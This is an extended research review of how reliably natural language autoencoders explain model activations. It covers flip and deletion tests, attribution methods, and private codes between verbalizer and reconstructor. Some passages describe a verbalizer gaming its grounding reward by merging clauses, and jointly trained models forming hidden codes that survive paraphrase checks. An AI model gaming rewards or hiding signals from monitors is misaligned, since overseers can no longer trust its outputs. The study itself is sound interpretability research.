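This may be right, but the results don't establish it, because a related false claim usually implies something true. Suppose an explanation wrongly claims that a passage mentions King Jungjong, when the passage is about another Joseon king. The claim still correctly implies that the passage is about Korean history, so deleting the claim also removes that information. A reconstructor that responded only to true information could therefore produce the same pattern. Flipping the claim would be more informative, since a researcher can change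 the king and keep the dynasty.

The deletion test also covered only claims about the input text, so it provides no evidence about how the reconstructor would treat a claim such as "the model suspects a test".

### Adding a claim about the model's processing

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Jai Sood tested a claim about a model's processing by adding it to explanations. Sood asked two open models questions with and without a user's opinion attached. If a model switched to the user's answer when the opinion was attached, Sood could be fairly sure that the opinion had influenced it.

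Sood then took 200 explanations for each model and made three longer versions of each by adding a sentence to the end. One sentence stated that the user's opinion had influenced the model, another stated that it had not, and the third was an unrelated sentence of similar length. If the reconstructor could use the information, the true sentence should have produced a better reconstruction than either of the others. But it did no better than the false sentence, and both did worse than the unrelated one.

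Sood suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether an opinion had changed the answer, because this information did not help reconstruction. The activations did carry some of the information, since a probe could partly separate the two kinds of case. Another possible explanation is that the reconstructor was insensitive to negation. The true and false sentences shared most of their words, including "moved by the opinion the user stated", and differed mainly in a "not", so such a reconstructor would have produced the same result even if the information was useful for reconstruction. Rewording the sentences to share few words would help to separate these explanations.

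### Dingeto's audit of 1,517 claims

Dingeto carried out a much larger test with flips, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Language models picked out the most noticeable specific claims in its explanations of ordinary web text, 1,517 in total, and wrote a flipped version of each. He scored the explanations with this formula:

$$\tilde{r}(z) = \frac{\cos(AR(z),\, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

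The cosine measures how closely the reconstruction and the activation point in the same direction, after subtracting the average activation. Without this subtraction, almost any two activations would look similar. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts, so a score of 0 is no better than chance and a score of 1 is perfect. The measured floor was −0.001, so correcting for it made almost no difference.

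The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but very few of their specific claims were grounded.

| Drop required | Share of claims grounded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, a claim in an explanation with the average score of 0.84 counted as grounded if flipping the claim lowered the score to below 0.79. About 32 of the 1,517 claims were grounded at this threshold.

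Any edit changes the score slightly, so Dingeto also used flips that should have had no effect to estimate this noise. In 95% of these, the score moved by no more than 0.017, just below the lowest threshold. Changes of more than 0.02 in the wrong direction occurred at a rate of 2 in 10,000. At that rate, noise would produce fewer than one such change among 1,517 claims, so it probably does not explain even the 4.2%.

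Dingeto calls these percentages lower bounds because the score can miss information that the activation contains. As a control, he appended candidate topics to explanations and ranked them by the resulting score. He knew which topic the activation encoded, but the ranking recovered it only 28% of the time. If flips miss specific claims at the same rate, the 2.1% would become about 7.5%, and the 4.2% would become 15%. This correction is rough because topics and specific facts may behave differently, but most of the claims would remain ungrounded on either figure.

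A flip can also have little effect because other claims in the explanation carry the same information. When Dingeto masked all the content words in an explanation at once, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.04. In *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, which describes adding a fact-checking reward to an NLA, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations together lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. The specific wording of an explanation, taken together, can therefore matter a great deal even when changing any one claim has almost no effect.

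Dingeto puts more weight on a comparison that does not involve flips. After correcting for chance, a probe scored 6% at recovering specific facts from single activations and 18% at recovering the gist. This suggests that many of the flips had no effect because the activation contained little about the fact. If so, the reconstructor's lack of response to those flips was correct.

Dingeto's results are compatible with those of the deletion test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared average effects, and true claims can have a larger average effect than false ones even if hardly any individual claim passes a fixed threshold. The two studies also used different NLAs, and Dingeto left out broad claims about a text's theme, which are the ones that tend to be accurate.

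### Flips with known answers

A stricter test of the reconstructor is to give it a true statement and a false one and compare their scores. Denamganaï did this for the same Qwen NLA, using his lineups of true and altered accounts for 96 conversations. This time the reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and he ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the activation.

When only one claim was different, the true account ranked above the altered one 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Over all the altered accounts, the figure was 54% with the right activation and 44% with one from a different conversation, so using the right activation helped. But this advantage nearly disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true account, with figures of 41% for the right activation and 40% for the wrong one. The reconstructor's rankings had apparently depended on how the true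 account was phrased, not on which claims were true.

These accounts were not NLA explanations, and a reconstructor may do better with the kind of text it was trained on. Still, Denamganaï's experiment tests whether the reconstructor favours a true claim over a similar false one, which it would need to do to be usable as a fact-checker. Dingeto's audit shows only how often the reconstruction depends on a claim.

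### Edits that change too much

All flip tests assume that the edit changes only one claim. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to replace the *Sillok* with another book, and the model also changes the dynasty to keep the explanation consistent. The score may then drop sharply because the dynasty changed, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the title was grounded.

Dingeto found that faulty edits could ruin an audit. He compared two language models as editors and counted an edit as valid if it flipped the intended claim and changed nothing else. Valid edits made up 68.4% of a closed model's output and 99.3% of the output of Gemma-4-12B, an open model. Most of the invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim, and they made grounding look about seven times as common as it was.

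Less than a third of the edits were invalid, so the invalid ones must have had a large effect. If the real share of grounded claims is about 2%, a sevenfold increase would bring it to 14%. For that to happen, about 40% of the invalid edits would have to lower the score past the threshold.

Dingeto used the open model for the main audit and filtered out invalid edits. He also withdrew some results from an earlier experiment because oversized edits had contaminated roughly a third of the underlying labels. Interpreting a grounding rate therefore also requires knowing the share of valid edits. Without it, a rate of 14% could mean that the explanations are unusually good or that many of the edits were invalid.

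Masking avoids the need for an editor. In Dingeto's comparison, when flipping indicated that one claim was grounded and another was not, masking the grounded claim produced the larger drop 99.7% of the time. For this NLA, a researcher can therefore get nearly the same ranking of claims with one extra run of the reconstructor per claim. The two methods might not agree as well elsewhere, particularly if a reconstructor responded to the presence of a book title but not to which book it was.

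### Training the verbalizer to make grounded claims

One remedy for the low number of grounded claims is to reward the verbalizer for making them, which Dingeto tried in two ways. In one, he generated several explanations, kept those with the best clause-by-clause grounding scores and trained the verbalizer on them. In the other, he used the grounding score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the score he was training on.

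Neither method improved the results of the separate audit. At the middle threshold, 2.5% of claims were grounded after training with the first method and 2.0% after training with the second, compared with 2.1% before training. The differences at the other two thresholds were also within the margin of error.

The verbalizer raised its reward by restructuring sentences. It controlled how the text was divided into clauses, and the reward depended on that division. Suppose editing any one of three short clauses lowers the score by 0.02, and a clause counts as grounded only if editing it lowers the score by more than 0.05. If the verbalizer merges the three into one clause and their effects add up, editing that clause lowers the score by 0.06. The share of grounded clauses rises from zero to 100%, although the explanation still makes the same three claims.

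Choosing among finished explanations did not help much either. Dingeto generated five explanations for each activation and had a language model select the most truthful. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because few of the explanations were mostly true.

The fact-checking reward from the Qwen 3.6-27B experiment was more successful. It directly rewarded agreement with the text, whereas Dingeto's training rewarded an effect on the reconstruction. The experiments also used different models, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that someone who wants true claims should reward truth where they can check it, rather than use grounding as a substitute.

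### Grounded or not, true or not

Dingeto sorts claims into four cases by whether they are grounded and whether they are true. In the table, "true" means true of the input text.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The wording helps the reconstruction, and the text supports the claim. | The wording helps the reconstruction, but the text does not support the claim. |
| **Not grounded** | The text supports the claim, but changing it has little effect on the score. | The text does not support the claim, and changing it has little effect on the score. |

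The best result the two checks can give is that a claim is both grounded and true. This is reasonable evidence that the activation carries the information in the claim, or something closely associated with it, but it does not show that the model later uses this information.

A claim that is grounded but false may still be a clue to what the activation encodes. For example, an explanation that names the wrong king can still indicate the century. Such a claim can also be part of a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, as Dingeto found in experiments with synthetic stories. In that case, its ordinary meaning does not reveal what the activation encodes.

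A true claim that is not grounded may be a lucky guess by the verbalizer about something the activation does not encode. It is also possible that the activation encodes the fact, but the reconstructor either does not use the claim or gets the same information from another part of the explanation. The flip test cannot distinguish these possibilities. When a claim is both false and ungrounded, the simplest account is that the verbalizer made it up, and a researcher can usually ignore the claim.

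Dingeto's figures show that a claim's row in this table does little to predict its column, because failing the flip test is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Of 1,000 specific claims from the Qwen NLA, about 21 would be grounded at his middle threshold, and about 253 would be true by his estimate of the error rate. Even if all 21 grounded claims were true, the other 232 true claims, more than nine in ten, would fail the test just as the false ones do.

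In that case, learning that a claim is not grounded would lower its probability of being true from 25.3% to 23.7%. If all 21 grounded claims were false instead, the probability would rise to 25.8%. Failing the test is thus almost no evidence either way. (The calculation is approximate, since the error rate comes from a different sample of explanations, and the rate that Lek and colleagues found for this NLA is higher still.)

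Passing the test could in principle be more informative, but it is not reliable evidence of truth. Dingeto also trained an NLA for an ordinary version of Pythia-160M and checked the words it reported against the text. At the lowest threshold, 48% of the words were grounded but only 6% were true, so at least 87% of the grounded words were false.

For a claim such as "the model suspects a test", the flip test shows only which row of the table applies. If the claim is grounded, the model may really suspect a test, or the words may help the reconstructor in some other way, such as by indicating that the scenario is contrived.

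## Claims that overlap or depend on one another

Editing one claim can leave the score unchanged because another claim carries the same information. The NLA explanation of the carrot couplet mentions a rabbit more than ten times across all five paragraphs. Deleting any one mention would leave the reconstructor with plenty of others, so a researcher who tested them one by one could conclude that none mattered. To change what this explanation conveyed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every "rabbit" to "mouse" at once, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".

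A small invented example shows how far single edits can mislead. Suppose an explanation of a Korean passage makes three claims:

1. The passage concerns the Joseon dynasty.
2. The passage mentions King Jungjong.
3. The passage has the style of a chronicle.

The explanation scores 0.6 if it contains claim 1, claim 2 or both, because the king's name also identifies the dynasty. Claim 3 adds another 0.2, so the explanation with all three claims scores 0.8. Removing only claim 1 or only claim 2 doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.6.

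Claims can also depend on one another. "He came to the throne in 1506" is not much use in an explanation that doesn't say which country he ruled. If claims 1 and 2 added the 0.6 only when both were present, removing either would lower the score by the full 0.6.

| Claims removed | Loss if either 1 or 2 is enough | Loss if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
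| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The losses from removing single claims add up to 0.2 in one case and 1.4 in the other, although the full score is 0.8 in both. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, call inputs redundant if their combined influence is less than the sum of the parts, and synergistic if it is more. Four scores are enough to classify a pair of claims. Writing v for the score of an explanation that contains the listed claims:

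$$I_{12} = v(1,2,3) - v(2,3) - v(1,3) + v(3)$$

This comes to −0.6 when either claim alone is enough and +0.6 when both are needed. If it is zero, the effects of the two claims are additive, at least while claim 3 is present.

### Sharing out the score

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. To calculate it for an explanation, one adds the claims one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. For claim i in an explanation with n claims, this gives:

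$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

S ranges over the sets of claims that could be added before claim i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those claims come before it.

Three claims can be arranged in six orders. When either claim 1 or claim 2 is enough, claim 1 adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before claim 2 and nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.3. Claim 2 also gets 0.3 and claim 3 gets 0.2, so the values add up to the full 0.8. For longer lists, researchers usually sample random orders, as *TracLLM* (2025) describes for finding which texts influenced a language model's answer.

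Shapley values handle duplicates much better than leave-one-out, which removes one item at a time. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses teams of AI agents in which each agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out gives these agents no credit for work their clones can do. In one case with overlapping agents, a game-theoretic method gave three agents 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

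But a Shapley value divides up the score and does not measure truth. If the passage is really about King Seonjo, claim 2 is false, but it still gets 0.3, the same as the true claim about the dynasty. The value also depends on what else the verbalizer wrote. If a fourth claim also revealed the dynasty, each of the three overlapping claims would get 0.2. If the verbalizer had combined claims 1 and 2 in one sentence that counted as a single claim, that claim would get 0.6.

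Shapley values also do not distinguish redundancy from synergy. If claims 1 and 2 add the 0.6 only together, claim 1 adds 0.6 whenever it comes after claim 2, which again happens in half the orders. The values are still 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone who saw only these values could not predict whether deleting claim 1 would lower the total by 0.6 or leave it unchanged.

### Two experiments on specific claims

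Redundancy might explain why two experiments on NLAs seem to conflict. Dingeto flipped specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of the flips noticeably lowered the score. But the developer who added a fact-checking reward to an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B replaced all the names, numbers and quotations at once with others of the same kind, and found a large loss. For comparison, the developer also changed the topics and styles but kept the specifics.

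| NLA | Loss of FVE, specifics swapped | Loss of FVE, abstract content swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 0.219 | 0.072 |
| Released by Anthropic | 0.394 | 0.103 |

The released NLAs had an FVE of 0.712 in the developer's tests, so swapping the specifics removed more than half of it.

In one explanation, replacing "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" with "Austin" lowered the FVE for that sample by 0.89. Changing the abstract content instead, by replacing a "technical geospatial context" with a "financial accounting scenario", lowered it by only 0.003. The two names could easily be redundant, because Bing Maps and Redmond both point to Microsoft. If a researcher replaced only one, the other would still point the reconstructor to Microsoft. However, nobody has published results for the single swaps in this explanation, and the experiments could be reconciled in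 several other ways.

Part of the gap comes from using different measures. Dingeto used the cosine, c, between the reconstruction and the activation after subtracting the average activation from both. If the two lie equally far from that average, FVE equals 2c − 1. Dingeto's average score of 0.84 would then correspond to an FVE of 0.68, close to the developer's 0.712, and a loss of 0.394 in FVE would be a loss of about 0.20 on Dingeto's scale.

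That loss could consist of many small effects with no redundancy, but this seems unlikely. If an explanation contained ten specifics that contributed equally, each would account for 0.02, well below the 0.05 threshold used for the 2% figure. But only 4.2% of claims in the audit caused a drop of more than 0.02, so nearly all the others would have to fall just short of 0.02.

The experiments also differed in what they edited. Dingeto flipped only the most noticeable specific claims, while the developer replaced every name, number and quotation, which could also change the topic. A reconstructor that reads "Stripe Payment" will presumably produce an activation closer to one about payments than to one about maps. Some of the lost FVE may therefore come from a change in the gist, which Dingeto's edits were designed to avoid.

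Finally, swapping many words can produce text unlike the reconstructor's training data. In Dingeto's tests, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after a paraphrase and to 0.70 after replacing words with synonyms, though neither should change the meaning much. Shuffling the words cut it to 0.32. Strange text can therefore lower the score by itself. But the developer's abstract rewrite also produced odd combinations, such as an accounting scenario about Bing Maps, and it lowered the score only about a quarter as much as swapping specifics did. Oddness is therefore unlikely to explain most of that larger loss.

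Redundancy probably plays some part, but these experiments cannot show how large it is. A better test would be to flip every specific detail in the same explanation, first singly and then together, using the same replacements and the same measure. A joint loss much larger than the sum of the single losses would be good evidence of redundancy. Dingeto saved the change in score for every claim he flipped, so the single-flip half of this experiment already exists.

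### How much depends on the last paragraph

Much of the score may come from the explanation's last paragraph, which researchers care little about. The NLA for Gemma-3-12B nearly always writes three short paragraphs: one on the kind of document, one that quotes and interprets the nearby text, and one on the last token. According to *some observations about nla explanations*, deleting the last paragraph raised the reconstruction error far more than deleting the other two together. This fits the earlier finding that an NLA trained only on such final paragraphs could reach an FVE of 0.67. It might also help explain the developer's result, because swapping all quotations would change the quoted last words too.

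The same experiment shows that the choice of edit matters for groups of claims as well as for single claims. Replacing paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation was consistently worse than deleting them. A large loss after a swap can therefore come partly from the misleading new text, not only from the removal of the old text.

The last paragraph isn't always the most important part, however. *nla thought anchors* examined explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA while the model worked on school mathematics problems, and found that the first sentence mattered most for reconstruction. The experiment generated 40 alternative samples for each sentence. Replacing the first sentence can change everything the verbalizer writes after it, whereas deleting a paragraph leaves the others unchanged, so the two results may differ because of the method as well as the model and the texts.

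Training with a length penalty is another way to test how much of an explanation is dispensable. *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B that lost a small amount of reward for each token they wrote. With the smallest penalty, explanations had 28% fewer tokens and the FVE rose by 0.007. With twice that penalty, they were about 40% shorter and the FVE was only 0.015 lower. Under the heaviest penalty, explanations often shrank to a few words that repeated the end of the input.

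This suggests that ordinary explanations contain text that can be cut, which could be redundant claims, claims that never helped, or long-winded phrasing. The shorter explanations used terser wording, and the experiment did not separate the effect of that wording from the effect of leaving information out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that summarising explanations of Claude's activations in two or three sentences substantially reduced the FVE, which would be surprising if most of the claims repeated one another. The shortened NLAs had an advantage over these summaries because their verbalizers had learned which words to keep.

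### Testing claims in groups

Instead of removing claims one at a time, researchers can remove many random groups and work out which claims best account for the scores. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find which parts of a supplied text led a language model to a particular response. They delete random sets of sentences, measure how probable the original response remains, and fit a linear model to the results. Applied to an explanation, the model would be:

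$$\hat{v}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if claim i is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w_i$ is its estimated contribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of them to zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text with 98 sentences. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), so few can be enough because a model often relies on only a few sources. An explanation whose score depended slightly on many claims would need more deletions.

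In the example where either claim 1 or claim 2 is enough, fitting the model to all eight possible sets of claims gives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with b = 0.15. Unlike deleting single claims, this shows that claims 1 and 2 matter. But the model predicts a score of 0.65 without claim 1, when the true score is 0.8. All eight predictions are wrong by 0.15, even though the model accounts for 71% of the variance in the scores. If both claims are needed instead, the weights are the same and only b changes.

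A researcher should therefore check the model's predictions on new sets of claims, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. They also distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. A sentence that the model misread can cause a false statement without supporting it. Similarly, a claim with a large weight can help the reconstructor without being true.

In group testing, which is also used to screen pooled blood samples, the researcher deletes half the claims at once. If the score doesn't change, all of them count as unimportant, and if it falls, the researcher splits that half and tests again. When only one of 16 claims matters, four tests are enough to find it. But the method can miss redundant claims. If claims 1 and 2 are in different halves, deleting either half leaves one of them in place, so the procedure can dismiss both. To catch this, the researcher can also score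 each group alone, where either claim would contribute its 0.6, although such a short text may be unlike any explanation in the reconstructor's training data.

Researchers can also group claims by meaning, as in the edit from rabbit to mouse. This tests a piece of information however often the explanation repeats it. But the researcher has to decide which claims belong together. Changing Jungjong to another Joseon king may require changing a date too, and changing him to a French king requires changing nearly everything.

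The number of scores grows quickly if a researcher wants to catch every possible interaction:

| Claims | Full text and single deletions | Pairs as well | Every possible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | about 10³⁰ |

Running a small reconstructor 1,024 times is feasible for one explanation with ten claims, but 1,000 such explanations would take about a million runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages for language models to read, found that leave-one-out is reasonable when compute is limited but less accurate than Shapley values. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out results. Such an approximation would reduce the number of runs, but the correct leave-one-out result for claims 1 and 2 would still be zero.

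Other methods look for interactions without trying every set. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why interactions matter with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit both "never" and "fails" with the positive tone, but don't show that it comes from the combination. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and chooses which words to hide so that it can identify them. With 100 inputs and combinations of up to five, it needs about 20,000 runs.

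ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in sentiment analysis and image captioning, where important combinations usually contained smaller combinations or single inputs that were also important. As they added more runs, a purely additive model stopped improving while ProxySPEX kept improving. Explanations of activations may not follow the same pattern, so a researcher would have to check this before relying on so few runs.

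### When many scores identify one contribution

Whole-explanation scores for many different sets of claims can identify each claim's contribution if the effects add up, meaning that each claim changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present. Random variation must also be small compared with that amount. Under these conditions, n + 1 well-chosen scores determine the contributions of n claims and the baseline, and fewer may be enough if most contributions are zero. The sets also have to vary the claims separately. If a researcher always deletes claims 1 and 2 together, the researcher can learn only their combined effect. Kang and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, called aliasing, in which a limited choice of sets leaves several effects added together.

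When claims interact, even a complete set of scores does not give each claim a unique contribution. The eight scores in the example show exactly how claims 1 and 2 overlap, but claim 1 contributes 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after claim 2. Its Shapley value of 0.3 is the average of the two. More data cannot settle which number is the real contribution, because each measures something different. Someone who wants to shorten the explanation needs to know that claim 1 adds nothing once claim 2 is included, while someone who wants to know whether the wording of claim 1 can help the reconstructor needs the 0.6. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines a similar choice for repeated passages, checking whether a method splits the credit among the copies or concentrates it on one.

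Some interaction is likely simply because the score is a squared distance. Suppose the reconstructor did nothing more than add a vector u₁ for claim 1 and a vector u₂ for claim 2. The error would be:

$$\lVert h - u_1 - u_2\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2h\cdot u_1 - 2h\cdot u_2 + \lVert u_1\rVert^2 + \lVert u_2\rVert^2 + 2u_1\cdot u_2$$

The last term depends on both claims. It is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular, and the claims' effects on the score then add up. If the vectors point in similar directions, it is positive, so the second claim improves the score less than it would have alone. A researcher with access to the reconstructor could avoid this problem by recording how each deletion changes the vector. But an actual reconstructor is a language model that reads the claims in context, so it may not simply add their vectors.

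All these methods describe how the reconstructor responds to different texts. Denamganaï points out that the verbalizer did not write the edited explanations, so his proof about exchanging words throughout an NLA does not apply to their scores. Those scores can therefore show something about the reconstructor that the original explanation's score cannot.

### Compensation inside networks

Researchers who ablate parts of a neural network face a similar difficulty. When they disable an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, later heads sometimes take over part of its work, an effect called self-repair. The output may then hardly change, even though the disabled head performed that work in the intact network. A reconstructor could compensate in a similar way if it used Jungjong's name as a clue to the dynasty only when no other claim mentioned it.

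Testing heads in groups can reveal some of these relationships. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They found interactions both within and between layers, and those within a layer became more important deeper in the network. They could remove more heads by accounting for these interactions than by using an additive model. The additive model gives each head one fixed value, so it can't represent a head that matters more once its backup is gone.

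## False wording that the score depends on

Flipping a false claim can lower the score because the claim is a useful clue, as when naming the wrong Joseon king still indicates the right century. The verbalizer and reconstructor may also have developed a private code, in which a word signals something unrelated to its ordinary meaning and only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer can use it.

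The earlier example of exchanging "Joseon" and "Ming" is an extreme case. The verbalizer writes "Ming" for every Joseon text, and the reconstructor reverses the exchange. Replacing "Ming" with a third dynasty would lower the score, so the claim would count as grounded even though it is false. Denamganaï notes that an audit based on reconstruction scores depends only on the verbalizer and the reconstructor. It includes no third reader who could show that the pair uses the word unusually.

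### How a false word becomes a signal

Joint training can turn a small chance difference in word choice into a code. Suppose two equally common kinds of activation, X and Y, point in perpendicular directions and differ in some way the verbalizer can detect, such as how formal the text is. Early in training, the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" for 60% of X activations and 40% of Y activations, and "compass" for the rest, regardless of which object the text mentions.

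The reconstructor learns to return the vector that best fits the activations behind each word. For "mirror", that vector points in the direction of 0.6X + 0.4Y. Its squared error is 0.34 when the activation is X and 0.89 when it is Y, and for "compass" these errors are reversed. The verbalizer therefore gets a higher reward for writing "mirror" when the activation is X, whether or not the text mentions a mirror, so training makes this more common. The reconstructor then moves its vector for "mirror" closer to X, which raises that reward further. If this continues until the verbalizer always writes "mirror" for X and "compass" for Y, the error falls to zero.

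Penalizing drift from ordinary prose does little to prevent this, because "mirror" is as ordinary a word as "compass". It can also happen without any intention to deceive, and Dingeto says his term "code" implies none.

Researchers who train AI models to communicate with each other had already encountered this problem. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker model describe one of two pictures so that a listener model could pick it out. Models trained together can develop conventions that people don't share, even when the descriptions are fluent and accurate. The study therefore also evaluated every speaker with a listener that had learned from captions written by people and did not change while the speaker trained. Lazaridou and colleagues expected this listener to be less prone to the problem.

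### Stories with known facts

To test for private codes, Dingeto generated short stories by filling five slots in a fixed template. Each story had a name (20 options), a place (12), an object (12), an activity (8), an ending (8) and some random filler sentences. He trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories and recorded its activation at the same point in each one, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

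The activation therefore cannot contain the activity or the ending, because the model has not reached them and the program picks them at random. It can contain the name, place and object. The name is useful to retain because it appears again later in the story. The place and object do not appear again, and they tend to fade. Because the program fills each slot separately, a wrong activity also provides no information about the right place.

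Dingeto then built an NLA for this model. The verbalizer first trained on descriptions of complete stories, so it learned to state all five facts, although it could only guess the last two. Joint training then rewarded it for good reconstructions.

For one story, the NLA's explanation scored 0.94, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto flipped each claim.

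| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the flip test counts the false place (the market), object (the mirror) and activity (the painting) as grounded, but not the one true claim (Mia). Someone who used the test to decide which claims to trust would keep the three false ones and discard the true one.

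Flipping "paint" had the largest effect, although the activation could not contain information about the activity. The word must have given the reconstructor some other information about the activation, but the experiment does not show what it was.

Dingeto found codes in all five of his standard training runs, three of which used these stories and two a marketplace scenario with customers, shops, items, payments and outcomes. One marketplace code also used a slot whose true value the activation could not contain. The explanations had average scores of 0.71 to 0.86, similar to the released Qwen NLA's 0.84, so these scores would not have revealed the problem.

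He detected the codes by comparing how often the claims in a slot were grounded with how often they were true. If 80% are grounded and 20% are true, at least 60% are both grounded and false. In the slots with codes, the gap between the two rates ranged from 30 to 80 percentage points. The comparison can miss codes, because true claims that are not grounded, like the one about Mia, shrink the gap.

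The verbalizer can use private codes even when the activation contains the facts. A probe could fully recover the value of one slot from the activation, yet the verbalizer stated it correctly 44% of the time in one run and 96% in another. Claims in that slot were grounded at least 76% of the time in every run. For the activity and ending, the verbalizer was no better than chance. In one run, 698 of 800 such claims were false, compared with about 700 expected from random guessing among eight options.

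### Replacing the reader

A different reconstructor should not be able to decode a code that two models developed together. Dingeto therefore trained a second reconstructor without the audited verbalizer's explanations and repeated the flips with it. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims remained grounded.

The second reconstructor also gave the explanations lower overall scores, by 0.17 to 0.38. By itself, this could simply mean that it was worse at reconstruction. The results for true and false claims help to distinguish the possible explanations:

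| Possible explanation | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| The new reader is weaker | Less often grounded | Less often grounded |
| The false words are clues any reader can use | Still grounded | Still grounded |
| The false words are a private code | Still grounded | Less often grounded |

A reader half as sensitive to every word would also have responded less to true claims. Dingeto's results match the last row.

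This varies one of Duhem's auxiliary hypotheses, the original test's assumption that the reconstructor took words in their ordinary sense. Dingeto changed the reconstructor but kept the activations and explanations the same, so neither can account for the difference in the results. The new reconstructor is also an auxiliary, but it can be checked against the true claims, much as Sober's tuberculosis kits were checked against patients with a known diagnosis.

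A reader that was good with names but poor with places could produce the same pattern if the true claims were concentrated in the slots that the activation retained best. That explanation seems unlikely, because in runs where Dingeto had trained the target model to keep the name, place and object readable, separately trained reconstructors responded to nearly all claims about them.

The new reconstructor might also have had trouble with the verbalizer's phrasing. To test this, Dingeto trained another reconstructor on descriptions that used different sentences and put the facts in a different order, so that only the slot words were the same. Across three runs, the results stayed within about 0.05 of the earlier ones.

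The method has a precedent in research on explanations that highlight the parts of an input behind a prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that train one model to select those parts and another to predict from them. The selection can then encode the answer, for instance if the selecting model always highlights "the" in a positive review and "a" in a negative one. The paper's test, EVAL-X, detects this encoding with a separately trained predictor.

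But a new reader can expose a code only if it responds to the code differently from the original reader. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to get around EVAL-X by highlighting a single word that already leads its predictor to the desired answer. One can find such words by querying the predictor or, without access to it, by training several similar models and taking their majority vote. EVAL-X did not detect either kind of encoding.

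Two reconstructors could also learn the same false associations from shared training data. For example, Claude's false statements in Zhang and Turner's experiment may have varied with the text in ways a reconstructor could learn. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's preferences among numbers also picks up the other model's favourite animal. A second reconstructor trained on the same false statements would probably learn many of the same patterns, so false claims could stay grounded after the swap.

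### Looking for hidden signals in real explanations

The evidence from NLAs for full-sized language models is more reassuring, although it comes mostly from a different kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for steganography, which is information hidden in a text beyond its apparent meaning. They rewrote explanations in ways that should preserve the meaning and measured the change in FVE. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French caused only small losses, which did not grow during training. They found little evidence of steganography in their NLAs, though they think it would probably appear if training optimized reconstruction strongly enough.

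Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

These results make it unlikely that most of the score depends on a code in punctuation, exact phrasing or the choice of function words. Paraphrasing should destroy such a code, but the code could survive the masking of content words. Instead, most of the score survived paraphrasing but not masking. The 11% lost in paraphrasing could still include some signals in the exact wording, or it could come from small changes in meaning and an unfamiliar style.

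Paraphrasing cannot rule out a code like the one in the story about Mia. A good paraphrase or a French translation would still place her at a market with a mirror, so a reconstructor that depends on those false details could keep using them. Masking content words would remove the details and lower the score, but it would also lower the score of an entirely true explanation. Neither test can therefore show whether the reconstructor uses the content words as a private code or for their ordinary meaning. Replacing words with synonyms is a little more informative, since a code might depend on the exact word "mirror", but names like Jungjong have no synonyms.

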